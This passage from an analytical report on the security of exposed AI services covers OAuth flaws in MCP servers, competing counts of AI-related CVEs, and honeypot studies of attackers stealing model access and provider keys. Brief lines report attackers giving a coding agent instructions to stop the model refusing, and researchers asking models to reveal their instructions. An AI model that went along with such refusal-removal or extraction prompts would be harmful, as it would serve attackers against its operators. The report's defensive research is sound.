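The 316 servers behind company access controls were probably among the better protected, and the test excluded them for that reason. The remaining 119 servers let an unknown program register and an unknown person log in, so they aren't representative of all 2,428.

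### Every tested server had a flaw

Zhou and colleagues connected to the 119 servers through a coding assistant and recorded the traffic. A program then looked for missing checks by reading the recorded messages and by sending altered ones from the researchers' own accounts. It raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand. Every server had at least one confirmed flaw.

| Flaw | Servers | Share of 119 |
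|---|---|---|
| Registration accepts any callback address from an unknown program | 114 | 95.8% |
| The server lets a program skip PKCE or use its weaker form | 81 | 68.1% |
| The consent page doesn't show where the login result will go | 72 | 60.5% |
| The server doesn't check the callback address strictly against the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
| The server accepts the ID of a program that never registered | 12 | 10.1% |
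| PKCE protects the first login but not the second one, to another service | 12 | 10.1% |
| The server doesn't check whether someone has altered the return address during the second login | 7 | 5.9% |
| The one-time code works more than once | 6 | 5.0% |
| The value that ties a login to the user's session is missing or easy to guess | 3 | 2.5% |

The rows add up to 335, not 325, so the paper has a counting error somewhere. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

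The most common flaw follows almost directly from the purpose of dynamic registration, which is to let unknown programs register. A server could accept only callback addresses on the user's own computer or at well-known AI companies, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, but it would then reject any new, unknown web-based assistant. The researchers tested only servers with dynamic registration, so the 95.8% figure doesn't cover the 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise it.

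Even if that flaw is not counted, at least 102 of the 119 servers (85.7%) had a problem with PKCE or with the consent page. Without PKCE, someone who intercepts the one-time code may be able to use it. The PKCE problem is harder to excuse in a server than in an application, because the server can refuse any login that leaves PKCE out.

These flaws can let an attacker take over a user's account, and the study led to nine CVE numbers, one of them for the open customer database found earlier in the study. But most of the attacks work only if a user approves a deceptive login request, whereas a stranger can get into a server that has no authentication without any action by a user. A flawed OAuth login is therefore usually much better than none, and a count of servers "with at least one flaw" doesn't show that difference.

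Incomplete OAuth checks also occur outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed, and 43% of those that supported PKCE could be made to work without it. The 68.1% for MCP is higher than that 43%, but the two studies chose their samples differently.

A correct login can also fail to protect the tools behind it. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers to see whether each one checks who is calling before it runs a tool. In 2,846 of them (46.4%), the check was missing, or the server obtained permission once and then reused it for any later caller. If a user lets such a server post to a social media account, another program that can reach the server could post there too, without logging in. The severity depends on who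 can reach the server, which may be only the user's own programs on a laptop but could be anyone on the public internet.

### A sample with a login on 95% of servers

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, September 2026) seems to give a much better picture of MCP, reporting that 94.6% of servers on commercial hosting platforms enforce OAuth.

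Sohail took server addresses from two public registries, where developers list servers for others to use. The sample included all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a company that both lists and hosts MCP servers: the 50 most used, 50 from the middle of its ranking and 50 from much further down. Sohail could reach only 76 of the 179 addresses.

| Registry | Reachable | Required a credential | Open | Connection failed later |
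|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smithery | 56 | 53 | 0 | 3 |
| Official MCP registry | 20 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Both | 76 | 63 | 7 | 6 |

The 94.6% is 53 of 56 servers, all on Smithery, so it describes one company rather than commercial platforms in general. Smithery puts every server it hosts behind its own gateway, which requires a login, so the 53 refusals in effect reflect a single decision by Smithery. Sohail also inferred the use of OAuth from 401 and 403 replies and from how the gateway works, without completing any logins. Such replies don't show how a server would do on any of the tests that Zhou and colleagues ran on their 119 servers.

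The date of the data is unclear too. Sohail gives it as June 2025 but used a scanner version from 2026.

Outside Smithery, the two studies agree fairly well. Seven of the 20 servers from the official registry (35%) were open, compared with 40.55% in the Fudan-led study. With only 20 servers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 59%, so this agreement is weak evidence.

The overall results differ because the researchers looked in different places. A registry lists servers that someone wanted strangers to find, often with a company behind them. It leaves out servers exposed by accident, such as a forgotten test server or an internal customer database, and these are the most likely to have no login. It also lists many servers that no longer run, which Sohail found was true of more than half of the sample.

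Scanning has the opposite weakness, because it usually misses servers like Smithery's, which share a single domain behind Cloudflare's network, unless the scanner knows each server's exact name. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed servers behind such networks. They also counted each address and port combination only once, so a platform that hosts a thousand servers at a few shared addresses could count as only a few. If they had counted another 2,000 servers behind a gateway like Smithery's, the open share would have fallen from 41% to 32%.

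Sohail's combined figure, that 83% of reachable servers required a credential, depends just as much on a sampling choice made in advance, since 150 of the 179 addresses came from Smithery. Giving the two registries equal weight lowers it to 72%. The Smithery result is useful to someone choosing a server from that directory, but the 40.55% figure is a better guide to what an attacker could find by searching the internet, even with its duplicates and possible decoys.

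## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI API, and how many are known

The Fudan-led group confirmed 325 login flaws on MCP servers, but the study led to only nine CVE numbers. Published totals of "AI vulnerabilities" mostly count CVEs and similar notices, so they leave out many weaknesses. People also confuse these totals with the number of machines that run an affected version, or the number of those machines that an attacker could break into.

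### One flaw in LiteLLM, counted three ways

CVE-2026-42208, the database flaw in the LiteLLM gateway, adds one to any total of disclosed vulnerabilities, however many organisations use the gateway.

The number of affected copies depends on which versions people have installed. GitLab lists the affected versions as 1.81.16 up to, but not including, 1.83.7, so operators who have updated to 1.83.7 are safe from this flaw, as are those still running a version older than 1.81.16. *CVE-2026-42208*, an advisory from the business software company Red Hat, rates the flaw as critical but states that Red Hat's own products don't use the vulnerable versions.

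An attacker can exploit an affected copy only if the flaw's conditions are met, such as having an account or an optional feature being turned on. This flaw requires neither, so anyone who can reach an affected gateway can probably exploit it, unless a proxy or firewall blocks the request. If the gateway accepts connections only from an office network, the attacker has to get into that network first.

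The severity score for the LiteLLM flaw doesn't take into account how many people run the software. GitLab gives the flaw 9.8 and GitHub gives it 9.3, probably because GitLab used version 3.1 of the scoring system and GitHub used version 4.

Misconfiguration is a separate problem and usually has no CVE. The 294 LiteLLM gateways that accepted the example administrator key would still accept it after an update, because their operators set it. The Hacker News reports that the example key exposed the gateways' provider keys, so the result can be much the same as with the database flaw.

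An AI API can be insecure even when its software works as its author intended. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a TrendAI report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, describes 70 public hosts with an MCP tool called `execute_sql`, which lets an AI agent query a database. If such a server has no login, a stranger can read the database without exploiting any flaw in the software.

The terms "vulnerability" and "misconfiguration" overlap. Wallarm's *API ThreatStats Report Q3 2025* (2025) classed 605 of the quarter's 1,602 API vulnerabilities as "Security Misconfiguration", including CVE-2025-48927, a diagnostic endpoint left open in a messaging product. An unsafe setting in a product can get a CVE number, but one operator's mistake normally doesn't.

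CVEs also provide little information about hosted APIs. When a provider fixes a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the provider has less reason to publish a notice. Wallarm acknowledges this gap in the KEV catalog. The counts below therefore mostly cover software that people install themselves.

### How Wallarm arrived at 98.9%

Wallarm counted 439 AI-related CVEs for 2024, up from 39 in 2023, and linked 98.9% of them to APIs. It classed 77.4% (about 340) as directly related, for example because an AI platform's API had weak authentication or broken access controls. Another 21.5% (about 94) were indirectly related, including flaws in an outside login service that the AI product relies on. The remaining 1.1% (about 5) were unrelated to APIs and involved only local files, configurations or particular hardware.

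Wallarm describes only one classification method in detail, the one it uses to rank API risks, which groups flaws by weakness type. The LiteLLM flaw, for example, is a SQL injection (CWE-89), which Wallarm puts under "Injections".

This method can sort API flaws by type, but it can't establish whether a flaw involves AI or an API. SQL injection, for example, occurs in both AI gateways and ordinary websites. Wallarm later wrote in its third-quarter report that its earlier editions had "relied primarily on keyword analysis" to categorise vulnerabilities. The AI and API labels behind the 98.9% therefore probably came mainly from words in the flaws' descriptions.

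Wallarm also used "API" very broadly. It included memory errors in "binary APIs", through which programs exchange raw data with graphics chips and other fast components. PaddlePaddle, a framework for building and training models, had the most CVEs on Wallarm's list, with 35. Developers often call such a framework from inside their own program, without a network request. Nearly all software has an API in this sense, because other software calls it. The 98.9% share is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't mean that nearly all the flaws were in network services that a stranger could contact.

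### The fall to 36%

In its 2026 edition, Wallarm counted 2,185 AI-related vulnerabilities for 2025, of which 786 (36%) were also API-related. It compared that share with the 77% that were directly API-related a year earlier, and omitted the 98.9% figure.

Wallarm doesn't say whether the new count excludes indirect links. If it does, the comparison is fair. But in the same paragraph, Wallarm calculates growth from 439, the number of all AI-related flaws in 2024, including about five that had nothing to do with APIs.

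| Starting point in 2024 | Flaws | Share of AI-related flaws | Growth to 786 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly API-related | 340 | 77% | 131% |
| Directly or indirectly API-related | 434 | 99% | 81% |
| All AI-related, as in Wallarm's text | 439 | 100% | 79% |

Wallarm's chart has the correct 434 for 2024, but it gives 768 for 2025 where the text has 786. Only 786 produces the 36%.

The 2026 edition barely explains the fall. A caption includes the words "definitions tightened" but doesn't specify which definitions or how they changed, while Wallarm's blog attributes the lower share to a wider classification of AI. Both explanations could be true. A narrower definition of API would reduce the number of matches, and a wider definition of AI would increase the total they are divided by. Either change would lower the percentage even if AI products had stayed the same.

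Wallarm's counts of API-related and AI-related vulnerabilities for the second quarter of 2025 more than doubled when it changed its method. In August, Wallarm (2025) announced 639 API-related CVEs for the quarter, including 34 related to AI. It then recounted the same quarter using a new method, which also identifies the type of API, and found 1,341 API-related vulnerabilities and 77 related to AI.

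The annual total doesn't seem to follow the new quarterly method either. Wallarm counted 2,943 API-related vulnerabilities in the second and third quarters combined, but 11,053 for the whole year. The other two quarters would need to average 4,055 each, about two and a half times the third-quarter figure. Its analysis of the KEV catalog has a similar mismatch, with API-related vulnerabilities making up 19% of the entries from the second and third quarters but 43% of those from the full year.

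Wallarm appears to have used three different definitions of "API-related" in little more than a year, so the fall from 98.9% to 36% is not evidence of a trend. The 36% figure is probably more useful, if only because the earlier definition seems to have excluded very little.

### TrendAI's count, with one method for every year

Girnus and colleagues searched CVE descriptions for keywords and had a language model check the matches. They used this method for every year from 2018 to 2025, so their annual figures are easier to compare with each other than Wallarm's are.

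| | Wallarm | Girnus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related flaws, 2023 | 39 | 692 |
| AI-related flaws, 2024 | 439 | 1,583 |
| AI-related flaws, 2025 | 2,185 | 2,130 |
| Growth, 2023 to 2024 | 1,025% | 129% |
| Growth, 2024 to 2025 | 398% | 35% |

TrendAI found about 18 times as many AI-related flaws as Wallarm for 2023, but slightly fewer for 2025. The most likely reason is that Wallarm had widened its definition of AI to about the same breadth as TrendAI's. If so, most of the growth in Wallarm's figures comes from the wider definition, and the 35% figure is much closer to the real increase in 2025.

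Wallarm and TrendAI reached similar totals for 2025, but they may not have counted the same flaws. Wallarm started from 67,058 security bulletins and TrendAI from 48,164 CVEs. For MCP alone, Wallarm counted 315 flaws and TrendAI 95.

TrendAI's definition of AI is broad too. Just over half (51.4%) of the 6,086 flaws it counted from 2018 to 2025 are in graphics processors and related hardware and software, including Nvidia's drivers. A driver flaw can matter to a company that runs models, but it also affects people who only play games, and it isn't a flaw in an AI-powered API.

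This may account for Wallarm's lower percentage. Suppose that 51.4% of Wallarm's 2,185 flaws were also in graphics hardware and drivers, and that none of those involved an API. Then 786 of the remaining 1,062 flaws would be API-related, or 74%, almost the same as the 77% for 2024. Wallarm doesn't disclose whether it included drivers, so this only illustrates how one such decision could produce nearly the whole fall.

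A narrower TrendAI category, tools and applications for language models, more closely matches AI-powered APIs. It includes vLLM and Langflow and grew from 419 flaws in 2024 to 756 in 2025. This count and Wallarm's 786 suggest that about 750 to 800 known flaws from 2025 were in the software behind AI-powered APIs. That range is a rough guide at best, because the two categories surely differ in what they include.

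TrendAI's method also produces errors. It attributes 102 flaws to MCP servers, 95 of them from 2025 and none from 2024. The other seven would have to be from 2023 or earlier, before MCP existed.

Girnus and colleagues give two figures for the share of scored AI flaws rated high or critical in severity, 26.2% and 48.9%. The second is correct, because 1,593 of the 3,257 flaws with a score were that severe. The 26.2% is a share of all 6,086 flaws, nearly half of which had no score.

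Researchers could also divide AI flaws by what goes wrong instead of by product. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort CVEs into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI. A single total of "AI vulnerabilities" combines problems that need very different fixes, such as a stolen model key and a prompt that tricks a model into misbehaving.

### Is AI security API security?

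Wallarm's slogan for its 2025 edition, "AI security is API security", seemed almost literally true because 98.9% of AI flaws were linked to APIs. Wallarm calls the statement "just descriptive" in its 2026 edition, although by its count 64% of AI-related flaws in that edition had no connection to an API.

The 36% is hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for ordinary software, where many vulnerabilities also involve APIs. Wallarm doesn't report that figure, but its totals are enough to calculate it.

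| Vulnerabilities in 2025 | API-related | Not API-related | Total | API-related share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related | 786 | 1,399 | 2,185 | 36.0% |
| Not AI-related | 10,267 | 54,606 | 64,873 | 15.8% |
| All | 11,053 | 56,005 | 67,058 | 16.5% |

An AI-related flaw was therefore about 2.3 times as likely as any other flaw to involve an API. If graphics drivers make up half of Wallarm's AI total, the ratio for the remaining AI flaws would be between four and five. This is decent evidence that APIs matter more in AI products than in software generally. It doesn't show that AI products have more API flaws than comparable products, because the table doesn't include the number of products or how closely anyone examined them.

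Wallarm also makes a more modest claim in the 2026 edition, that a company that can't secure its APIs can't secure its AI. This holds whether 36% or 98.9% of known AI flaws are API-related, since even the lower figure would leave over a third of them open. But a company that fixed every API flaw would still have the other 1,399 AI flaws to consider. Only 7% of API-related flaws involved AI.

Security Boulevard covered the 2026 edition in *Report Surfaces Higher Correlation Between API and AI Security*, a headline that suggests the link had grown stronger. The article omits the previous year's percentages, which were both far higher. It also describes the overlap as "well over 36%", but 786 of 2,185 is 35.97%.

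### More flaws, or more people looking?

A CVE records a flaw that someone found and reported, so the count rises when more people look for flaws. TrendAI's total jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mainly because Google audited its own machine-learning framework, TensorFlow. The audit probably made TensorFlow safer, but the higher count could be mistaken for a decline in AI security.

AI tools now do some of the searching for vulnerabilities. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reported that monthly CVE disclosures for all software doubled in 2026. If total disclosures run at twice the 2025 rate and AI's share stays at 4.42%, there would be about 4,260 AI-related CVEs a year, above TrendAI's forecast of 2,800 to 3,600 for 2026.

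Gibson (2026), in *AI vulnerabilities grew 10-fold in the first half of this year*, reported much faster growth, based on a count by the security company Kaspersky. A general doubling could not explain a tenfold rise. But Kaspersky counts flaws in AI services by its own definition, and a small starting number can easily produce a high growth rate, as with Wallarm's increase from 39 to 439.

Many flaws never enter these totals, so the number of disclosed flaws is a poor estimate of the number that exist. Girnus and colleagues examined 19,000 open-source MCP projects and estimated that 4% to 20% of them, or 760 to 3,800 projects, contained exploitable vulnerabilities. Their CVE data for 2025 include 95 MCP flaws. Some of the projects are probably experiments that nobody else has installed, and a CVE for those would help no one.

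### Matching versions on 113,926 n8n servers

A scanning company can estimate how many machines have a known flaw by comparing the version number each server reports with the versions listed in the CVE. This method, called version matching, is quick and doesn't require attacking the servers.

Censys did this for n8n, the most common product in its July 2026 count, and could read the version on 89% of the 113,926 hosts. Of those, 76% (76,991 hosts) ran a release with at least one critical flaw, according to Hinton. Censys counted flaws scored 9.0 or higher that became public between December 2025 and May 2026.

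The 76% applies only to hosts with a readable version. Among all 113,926 hosts, at least 68% were affected, and up to 79% if every host with an unreadable version was affected. Operators who hide the version number may be more careful than most, so the true figure is perhaps closer to 68%.

The typical n8n server was about four months out of date. That put it 103 releases behind, because n8n's developers publish a new release nearly every day. More than 80 n8n vulnerabilities became public in about nine months, so an operator who updates twice a year will almost always be running an affected version.

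### What a matching version leaves open

Version matching doesn't show that a stranger could take over 77,000 n8n servers, because it counts a server in the same 76% whether or not exploiting its flaw requires a login. Censys' *December 22 Advisory* describes CVE-2025-68613, a critical flaw that scores 9.9 but works only for someone who has already logged in. CVE-2026-21858, another critical flaw, scores 10 and requires no login, as Censys reported in January 2026.

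Censys recalculated the share without flaws that depend on particular settings and got 75.9%, almost the same as before. Most affected servers evidently had at least one other critical flaw. But this doesn't exclude flaws that require a login, so the 75.9% may still include many servers that only a logged-in user could attack.

The flaw that requires no login affects versions before 1.121.0, so a fixed version was available by January. If the typical server in July was four months behind, it was running a release from about March. At least half of the servers with a readable version were therefore probably too new to have this flaw, though some of them may have had another flaw that requires no login.

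A login requirement offers less protection on very old servers. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* describes how an attacker can combine the two flaws, using the one that needs no login to get in and the other to run commands. A third flaw, CVE-2025-68668, needs a login and depends partly on how the operator has configured the server.

Version numbers can mislead in other ways. Some software distributors repair a flaw in an old release without changing its main version number, so a repaired copy can look vulnerable. A firewall may block the request that an attack needs. A decoy may report an old version to attract attackers.

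The method also misses servers that are at risk for other reasons. In January, attackers published n8n add-ons that looked like ordinary integrations but stole credentials. Censys's check would not have flagged a server that ran the newest release of n8n with one of these add-ons installed.

Confirming that a flaw is exploitable on a particular server requires testing that server, which is generally illegal without the owner's permission. The 77,000 figure is best read as the number of exposed n8n servers that urgently needed an update. Delay is risky because n8n stores the credentials for every service it connects to.

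Such a number can also go out of date quickly. Censys followed servers running Cleo's file-transfer software, which isn't an AI product, and found that a median of 1.9% upgraded each month before October 2024. After a critical flaw became public, the rate rose to 38.4%. By the following January, after reports of attacks and a second fix, 63% had moved to a newer version, though Pogorelec notes that use of the oldest versions hardly declined.

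### Old versions of Langflow, Ollama and Chroma

Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, had 18 CVEs between 2024 and 2026. Fourteen scored above 8.0, and several let a stranger run code without logging in. Censys concludes that any copy exposed to the internet is "a critical finding". That may be sensible advice for a busy security team, but it doesn't distinguish a fully updated server from one with all 18 flaws.

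TrendAI measured the age of exposed software without matching it to particular flaws. Girnus and colleagues found that exposed Ollama servers had usually been online for about as long as their version had existed, which suggests that people install the program once and never update it. They suspect that an operator wants one particular model and sees no reason to change anything once it runs. Old software is more likely to have known flaws, but its age alone doesn't show which flaws it has or whether a stranger can exploit them.

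Girnus and colleagues saw the same pattern in about 2,500 exposed servers running Chroma, a database that AI applications use to find relevant text. The most common version was from January 2025. Chroma's developers changed its API that year, so some operators may have stayed on the old version to avoid breaking their applications. Girnus and colleagues also note that the newest version doesn't appear in the data, but it came out on 12 December and their data ends in the middle of that month.

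Updating Ollama removes the flaws that its developers have fixed, but it doesn't add a login to the local API, so strangers can still use an exposed server.

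## What attackers do to exposed AI services

Researchers study who contacts exposed AI servers, and why, by running honeypots that imitate Ollama, LiteLLM or similar services. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a honeypot, so apart from occasional mistakes, its log contains only scans, exploration and attacks.

### How a decoy imitates a model

InferD, a decoy that Hammouchi and Lenzini built at the University of Luxembourg, imitates nine programs that people run themselves and five cloud-style interfaces. It has no model. It answers each prompt with one of 40 to 60 prepared responses and changes a few details, such as the token count, so that repeated requests don't return identical text. It records any code a visitor sends but never runs it. The operating system also blocks it from opening connections to other machines, so an attacker can't use InferD against someone else.

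This safety makes the decoy easier to recognise. A visitor who asks a question with a checkable answer will notice that InferD can't reason, and a reply within milliseconds is suspicious because a real model takes seconds. Skilled attackers may leave once they notice these signs, so the log probably underrepresents them.

Other decoys let attackers go further. According to *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You*, by the AI security company Zenity, attackers can turn a permissive decoy against other targets, but researchers learn almost nothing from an obvious fake. Zenity spreads its decoys across several cloud providers and regions, which helps distinguish a scan of the whole internet from an attack on one place.

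The log of a honeypot, or decoy server, shows who made contact, what they requested and often what they wanted. It can't show how many real servers attackers have broken into, or how often their attempts succeed, because researchers decide which attacks appear to work on the decoy. An attack that fails on every updated server will appear to succeed if the decoy imitates an old version. But strangers who find an unadvertised decoy would probably also find a real server on the same port.

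### Eight weeks of InferD

InferD ran on a single server from May to July 2026 and received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. Of these addresses, 71% sent only one request. Requests to list the available models or fetch the root page made up 64% of the total.

About 1,660 addresses visited only once, and together they sent just 7% of the requests. The other 680 or so kept returning and sent an average of 33 requests each.

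Visitors to the imitation Ollama server mainly asked for models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, often in sizes that run on a consumer graphics card. Hammouchi and Lenzini suggest these visitors wanted cheap computing capacity rather than the most capable models, but caution that an Ollama decoy attracts tools that expect small models.

The most serious traffic was 601 requests (2.5% of the total) that three addresses sent to the imitation LiteLLM gateway. The requests carried a program for stealing credentials. On a real gateway, it would have searched for keys to AI providers, cloud platforms and other services, and returned them inside an ordinary-looking reply. A company that watches only for unusual outgoing connections could miss the theft.

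A second version of the program arrived three days after the first, with added support for Microsoft's cloud, so someone was evidently still developing it. The first version came from an address in Tunisia and the second from two addresses at a hosting company in Germany. Requests from all three addresses identified their software with the same unusual text, which suggests a shared tool, though not necessarily a single operator.

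InferD also contained credentials planted as bait, but nobody used them. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute this mainly to their set-up. The credential-stealing program never ran, and the researchers had not yet planted keys in places where thieves collect them, so the result isn't evidence that thieves ignore the keys they find. They describe the eight weeks as a test of the instrument, "not a measurement study", and don't generalize from one server to other exposed AI services.

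### Large totals from a few addresses

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, captured 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*. Two addresses sent 80,469 of them (88%) in eleven days. Their requests tested models from every major provider, mostly with harmless prompts such as "hi", apparently to find misconfigured proxies that would give the senders free access to paid models.

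*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 sessions in December and January on decoys run by Pillar Security, another AI security company. The report advises blocking a range of 256 addresses. One of the two addresses in GreyNoise's data is in that range, and it sent GreyNoise 30,514 sessions. The two companies therefore probably recorded some of the same operation, so their totals are not evidence of two separate waves of attacks.

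Traffic was similarly concentrated in Zenity's *Scanning for AI*, which covers decoys that ran from February to June 2026 and received about 60,000 short test prompts and version checks from 235 addresses. One address sent the same greeting 2,619 times to each of eight models, and another sent about 23,000 requests while trying 40 keys. If the 60,000 include both sets of requests, these two addresses sent almost three quarters of the total.

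*LLMjacking* (2026) describes a much smaller project that used a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to imitate a powerful AI server. It received 113,000 requests in a month, 23% of which were attempts to find or exploit AI functions.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoys of LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and other products. Some of the decoys ran the attackers' commands, so the report shows what attackers do after they get in. It gives no counts, so it can't show how common each attack was.

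| Source | Period | What was counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | May to July 2026 | Requests | 24,192 |
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | Sessions | 91,403 |
| Cohen and Fogel | December 2025 to January 2026 | Sessions | 35,000 |
| Zenity | February to June 2026 | Test prompts and version checks | About 60,000 |
| Zenity | February to June 2026 | Requests for the list of models | About 31,000 |
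| *LLMjacking* | One month | Requests of every kind | 113,000 |
| Wiz | 90 days | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

These totals can't show which periods were more dangerous, because a larger number may only mean that a company ran more decoys, and a session can contain several requests. Even the two single-machine projects differ widely, with the Raspberry Pi receiving about 3,800 requests a day and InferD about 430. Counting only the requests aimed at AI, the Raspberry Pi still received about 870 a day, twice InferD's total.

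### Telling researchers from attackers

Much of this traffic may come from people who mean no harm. For Intruder's survey, Marr sent "Hello" to thousands of Ollama servers, and Censys asked models to reveal their standing instructions. Zenity lists both short greetings and requests for a model's instructions as signs of reconnaissance, so a decoy that either survey reached would have logged the researchers as suspicious.

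One of two groups in GreyNoise's data used 62 IP addresses in 27 countries to try to make servers connect to an outside machine, which would confirm that a flaw could be exploited. GreyNoise thought this group, unlike the other, was probably made up of researchers or bug bounty hunters, because it used a standard testing service. However, a burst of 1,688 sessions over two days at Christmas suggested they were going beyond normal research.

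GreyNoise judged that the two busiest IP addresses belonged to a professional attacker. The prompts they sent were harmless, but GreyNoise's sensors had previously recorded the same addresses trying to exploit more than 200 other vulnerabilities. This is good but not conclusive evidence of hostile intent, because a hosting company can reassign an address to a new customer.

Zenity's evidence for a "broader malicious campaign" is weaker. It consists of the volume of requests, the lack of any verified harmless purpose, and other security services' flags on nine of the ten busiest addresses. A research scanner that contacts enough machines could also be flagged.

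The content of a visitor's requests is often a better guide to whether the visitor is hostile than the number of requests. In the InferD data, a substantial share of addresses belonged to known scanning services, but the three addresses that sent credential-stealing code were not on the networks of Censys or Shodan. These three are the clearest attackers in the sample and make up about 0.1% of its addresses. The true hostile share is probably higher, because someone who only lists the models at first may return later from another address to attack.

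### Do attackers find a new API in 29 seconds?

Attackers take just under 29 seconds on average to discover a newly deployed API, according to Wallarm's full report, quoted in SC Media's *APIs risk attack less than one minute from deployment*. The longest time was 34 seconds. Wallarm's December 2024 announcement used the phrase "in as little as 29 seconds", which makes the average sound like the fastest case (Wallarm, 2024).

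Security Boulevard's *Attackers Can Find New APIs in 29 Seconds* (2024) describes a Wallarm experiment that did not concern AI services. Wallarm wrote a simple mock API, placed it at 14 locations around the world without domain names, and published results after 20 days. The decoy answered in common API formats such as REST and GraphQL. Neither Wallarm's announcement nor the press coverage mentions a model or an AI product among the decoys.

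The decoy also listened on all 65,535 ports, according to ITPro's *Security researchers set up an API honeypot to dupe hackers*, so a scanner could find it through any port. A real Ollama server normally listens on one. Wallarm measured the time until the decoy received its first API request to any endpoint.

Port 80 received 19% of the requests. As a rough estimate, if discoveries followed the same proportions, an API exposed only on port 80 would have been found in about two and a half minutes (29 seconds / 0.19), and one on a port that receives 0.1% of requests in about eight hours.

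The AI decoys also suggest that exposed services are found within hours. Shodan found the Raspberry Pi within three hours, and the first probes reached InferD "within hours of exposure".

Wallarm's times are also oddly close together. If scanners arrived independently after an average wait of 29 seconds, the slowest of 14 servers would typically take about a minute and a half to receive its first request, but Wallarm's slowest took 34 seconds. Wallarm may have averaged many launches at each location, or the first requests may have come from something regular, such as a hosting company's check of new machines. The first visitor may also not have been an attacker, since a request from a research scanner would have counted too.

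Wallarm claims that attackers exploit unprotected APIs within a minute of discovery, but its decoy had no data to steal, so it could record only attempts. Still, an operator who exposes an AI server and plans to add a password the next day should expect strangers to find it before then.

### Theft of computing power and model access

Security companies call the unauthorised use of someone else's AI model "LLMjacking". On the Raspberry Pi, visitors tried to process technical documents and social media data and to write erotic novels. None tried to take control of the machine. They had no need to, because an open model server already offers what they wanted.

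Other visitors want a model to use for hacking. Zenity's *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who used the company's decoys this way between March and May 2026. Two connected programs that automatically find and exploit security weaknesses. The third connected a coding agent with instructions meant to stop the model from refusing requests. At least one operator targeted a live website. In June, the cloud security company Sysdig observed another automated hacking tool running on someone's exposed model. A self-hosted model is free for the attacker to use, and no commercial provider is watching for misuse.

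Attackers can also resell access. Cohen and Fogel link the traffic on their decoys to an online marketplace that offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Resale is a plausible motive for the scanning, but the decoys can't show how much stolen capacity the marketplace sold or whose it was.

They also found that the marketplace's tests followed public scans by two to eight hours on average, and inferred that its operators either monitored public scan results or ran their own scans. The delay alone is weak evidence for this, because InferD received a request about every three minutes, and almost any visit to a decoy that busy will come a few hours after some scan.

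Attackers on Wiz's decoys often wanted the machine as well as the model. They installed cryptocurrency miners, in one case hiding one in a folder named after a popular AI coding tool. On LiteLLM decoys, they searched the running gateway for its master key and asked the model to name itself. According to Wiz, the answer helps an attacker decide whether to steal the provider's key, use the model or move on.

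The cost to victims is poorly documented. Sysdig's widely quoted figure of $46,000 a day is a modelled worst case. The $82,000 in charges that Truffle Security mentioned came from a stolen key rather than an exposed server. For someone who runs an open model on their own hardware, the direct loss is mainly electricity and a slower machine, unless the intruder also reaches private data.

### Three break-ins and one near miss

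Microsoft (2026) investigated three break-ins that went well beyond scanning. In the clearest example, attackers searched a running LiteLLM gateway for provider keys, the master key and database passwords, and sent what they found to their own server. They installed cryptocurrency-mining software and removed traces of rival miners. They then used a stolen database password to copy the gateway's model settings and virtual keys, and left themselves a way to return.

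Microsoft thinks the attackers probably got in through a LiteLLM function for testing connections to MCP servers. InferD's 601 requests and the attacks on Wiz's decoys targeted the same function. Microsoft's case very likely shows that such an attack works on a real system, which decoys can't show.

The second target was RAGFlow, a program that lets a model answer questions from an organisation's documents. The attackers altered it to copy any provider key a user entered later. They installed no mining software there, so they seem to have wanted only the keys. The third was Kestra, which runs automated workflows and isn't specifically an AI product. The attackers mined cryptocurrency there and looked for secrets in other programs on the same machine.

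Microsoft is highly confident that the attackers entered all three systems through an exposed interface. It doesn't name the victims or estimate their financial losses. Three cases chosen for a report also can't show how common such break-ins are.

At Smithery, the company that lists and hosts MCP servers, researchers found the problem before attackers did. GitGuardian's *Breaking MCP Server Hosting* describes a fault in how Smithery prepared customers' servers that let a customer read files outside their own project. One file contained a credential whose excessive permissions gave GitGuardian control of more than 3,000 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers. A criminal could have used it to collect the keys that customers sent to those servers.

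GitGuardian discovered the fault on 10 June 2025 and reported it three days later. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault.

Wallarm nevertheless lists the case among its ten most important API breaches of 2025 and gives the damage as "3,000+ servers". That is the number of servers GitGuardian could have reached, not the number that criminals broke into. Wallarm also describes the servers as exposed, although the fault was in Smithery's system for building them and a login on each server would not have helped.

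The same list includes LangSmith, a tool for monitoring AI applications, and cites an article about a bug that "could expose" users' keys. Wallarm counts nine incidents at AI companies among the 60 API breaches it analysed for 2025. The nine presumably include the Smithery case, so the figure mixes flaws that researchers found with any criminal attacks.

Wallarm writes in its 2025 edition that attackers made a financial institution's chat assistant give false advice, and that others stole government datasets through a tool for managing machine-learning projects. It names no victim and cites no source for either incident, so outsiders can't check what happened.

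## Whether AI APIs are less secure than APIs in general

To show that AI APIs are less secure than other APIs, a researcher has to measure both in the same way. Most measurements of AI services leave out other services, and the best-known claims that AI is worse don't include a comparable figure for other APIs.

### What a fair comparison needs

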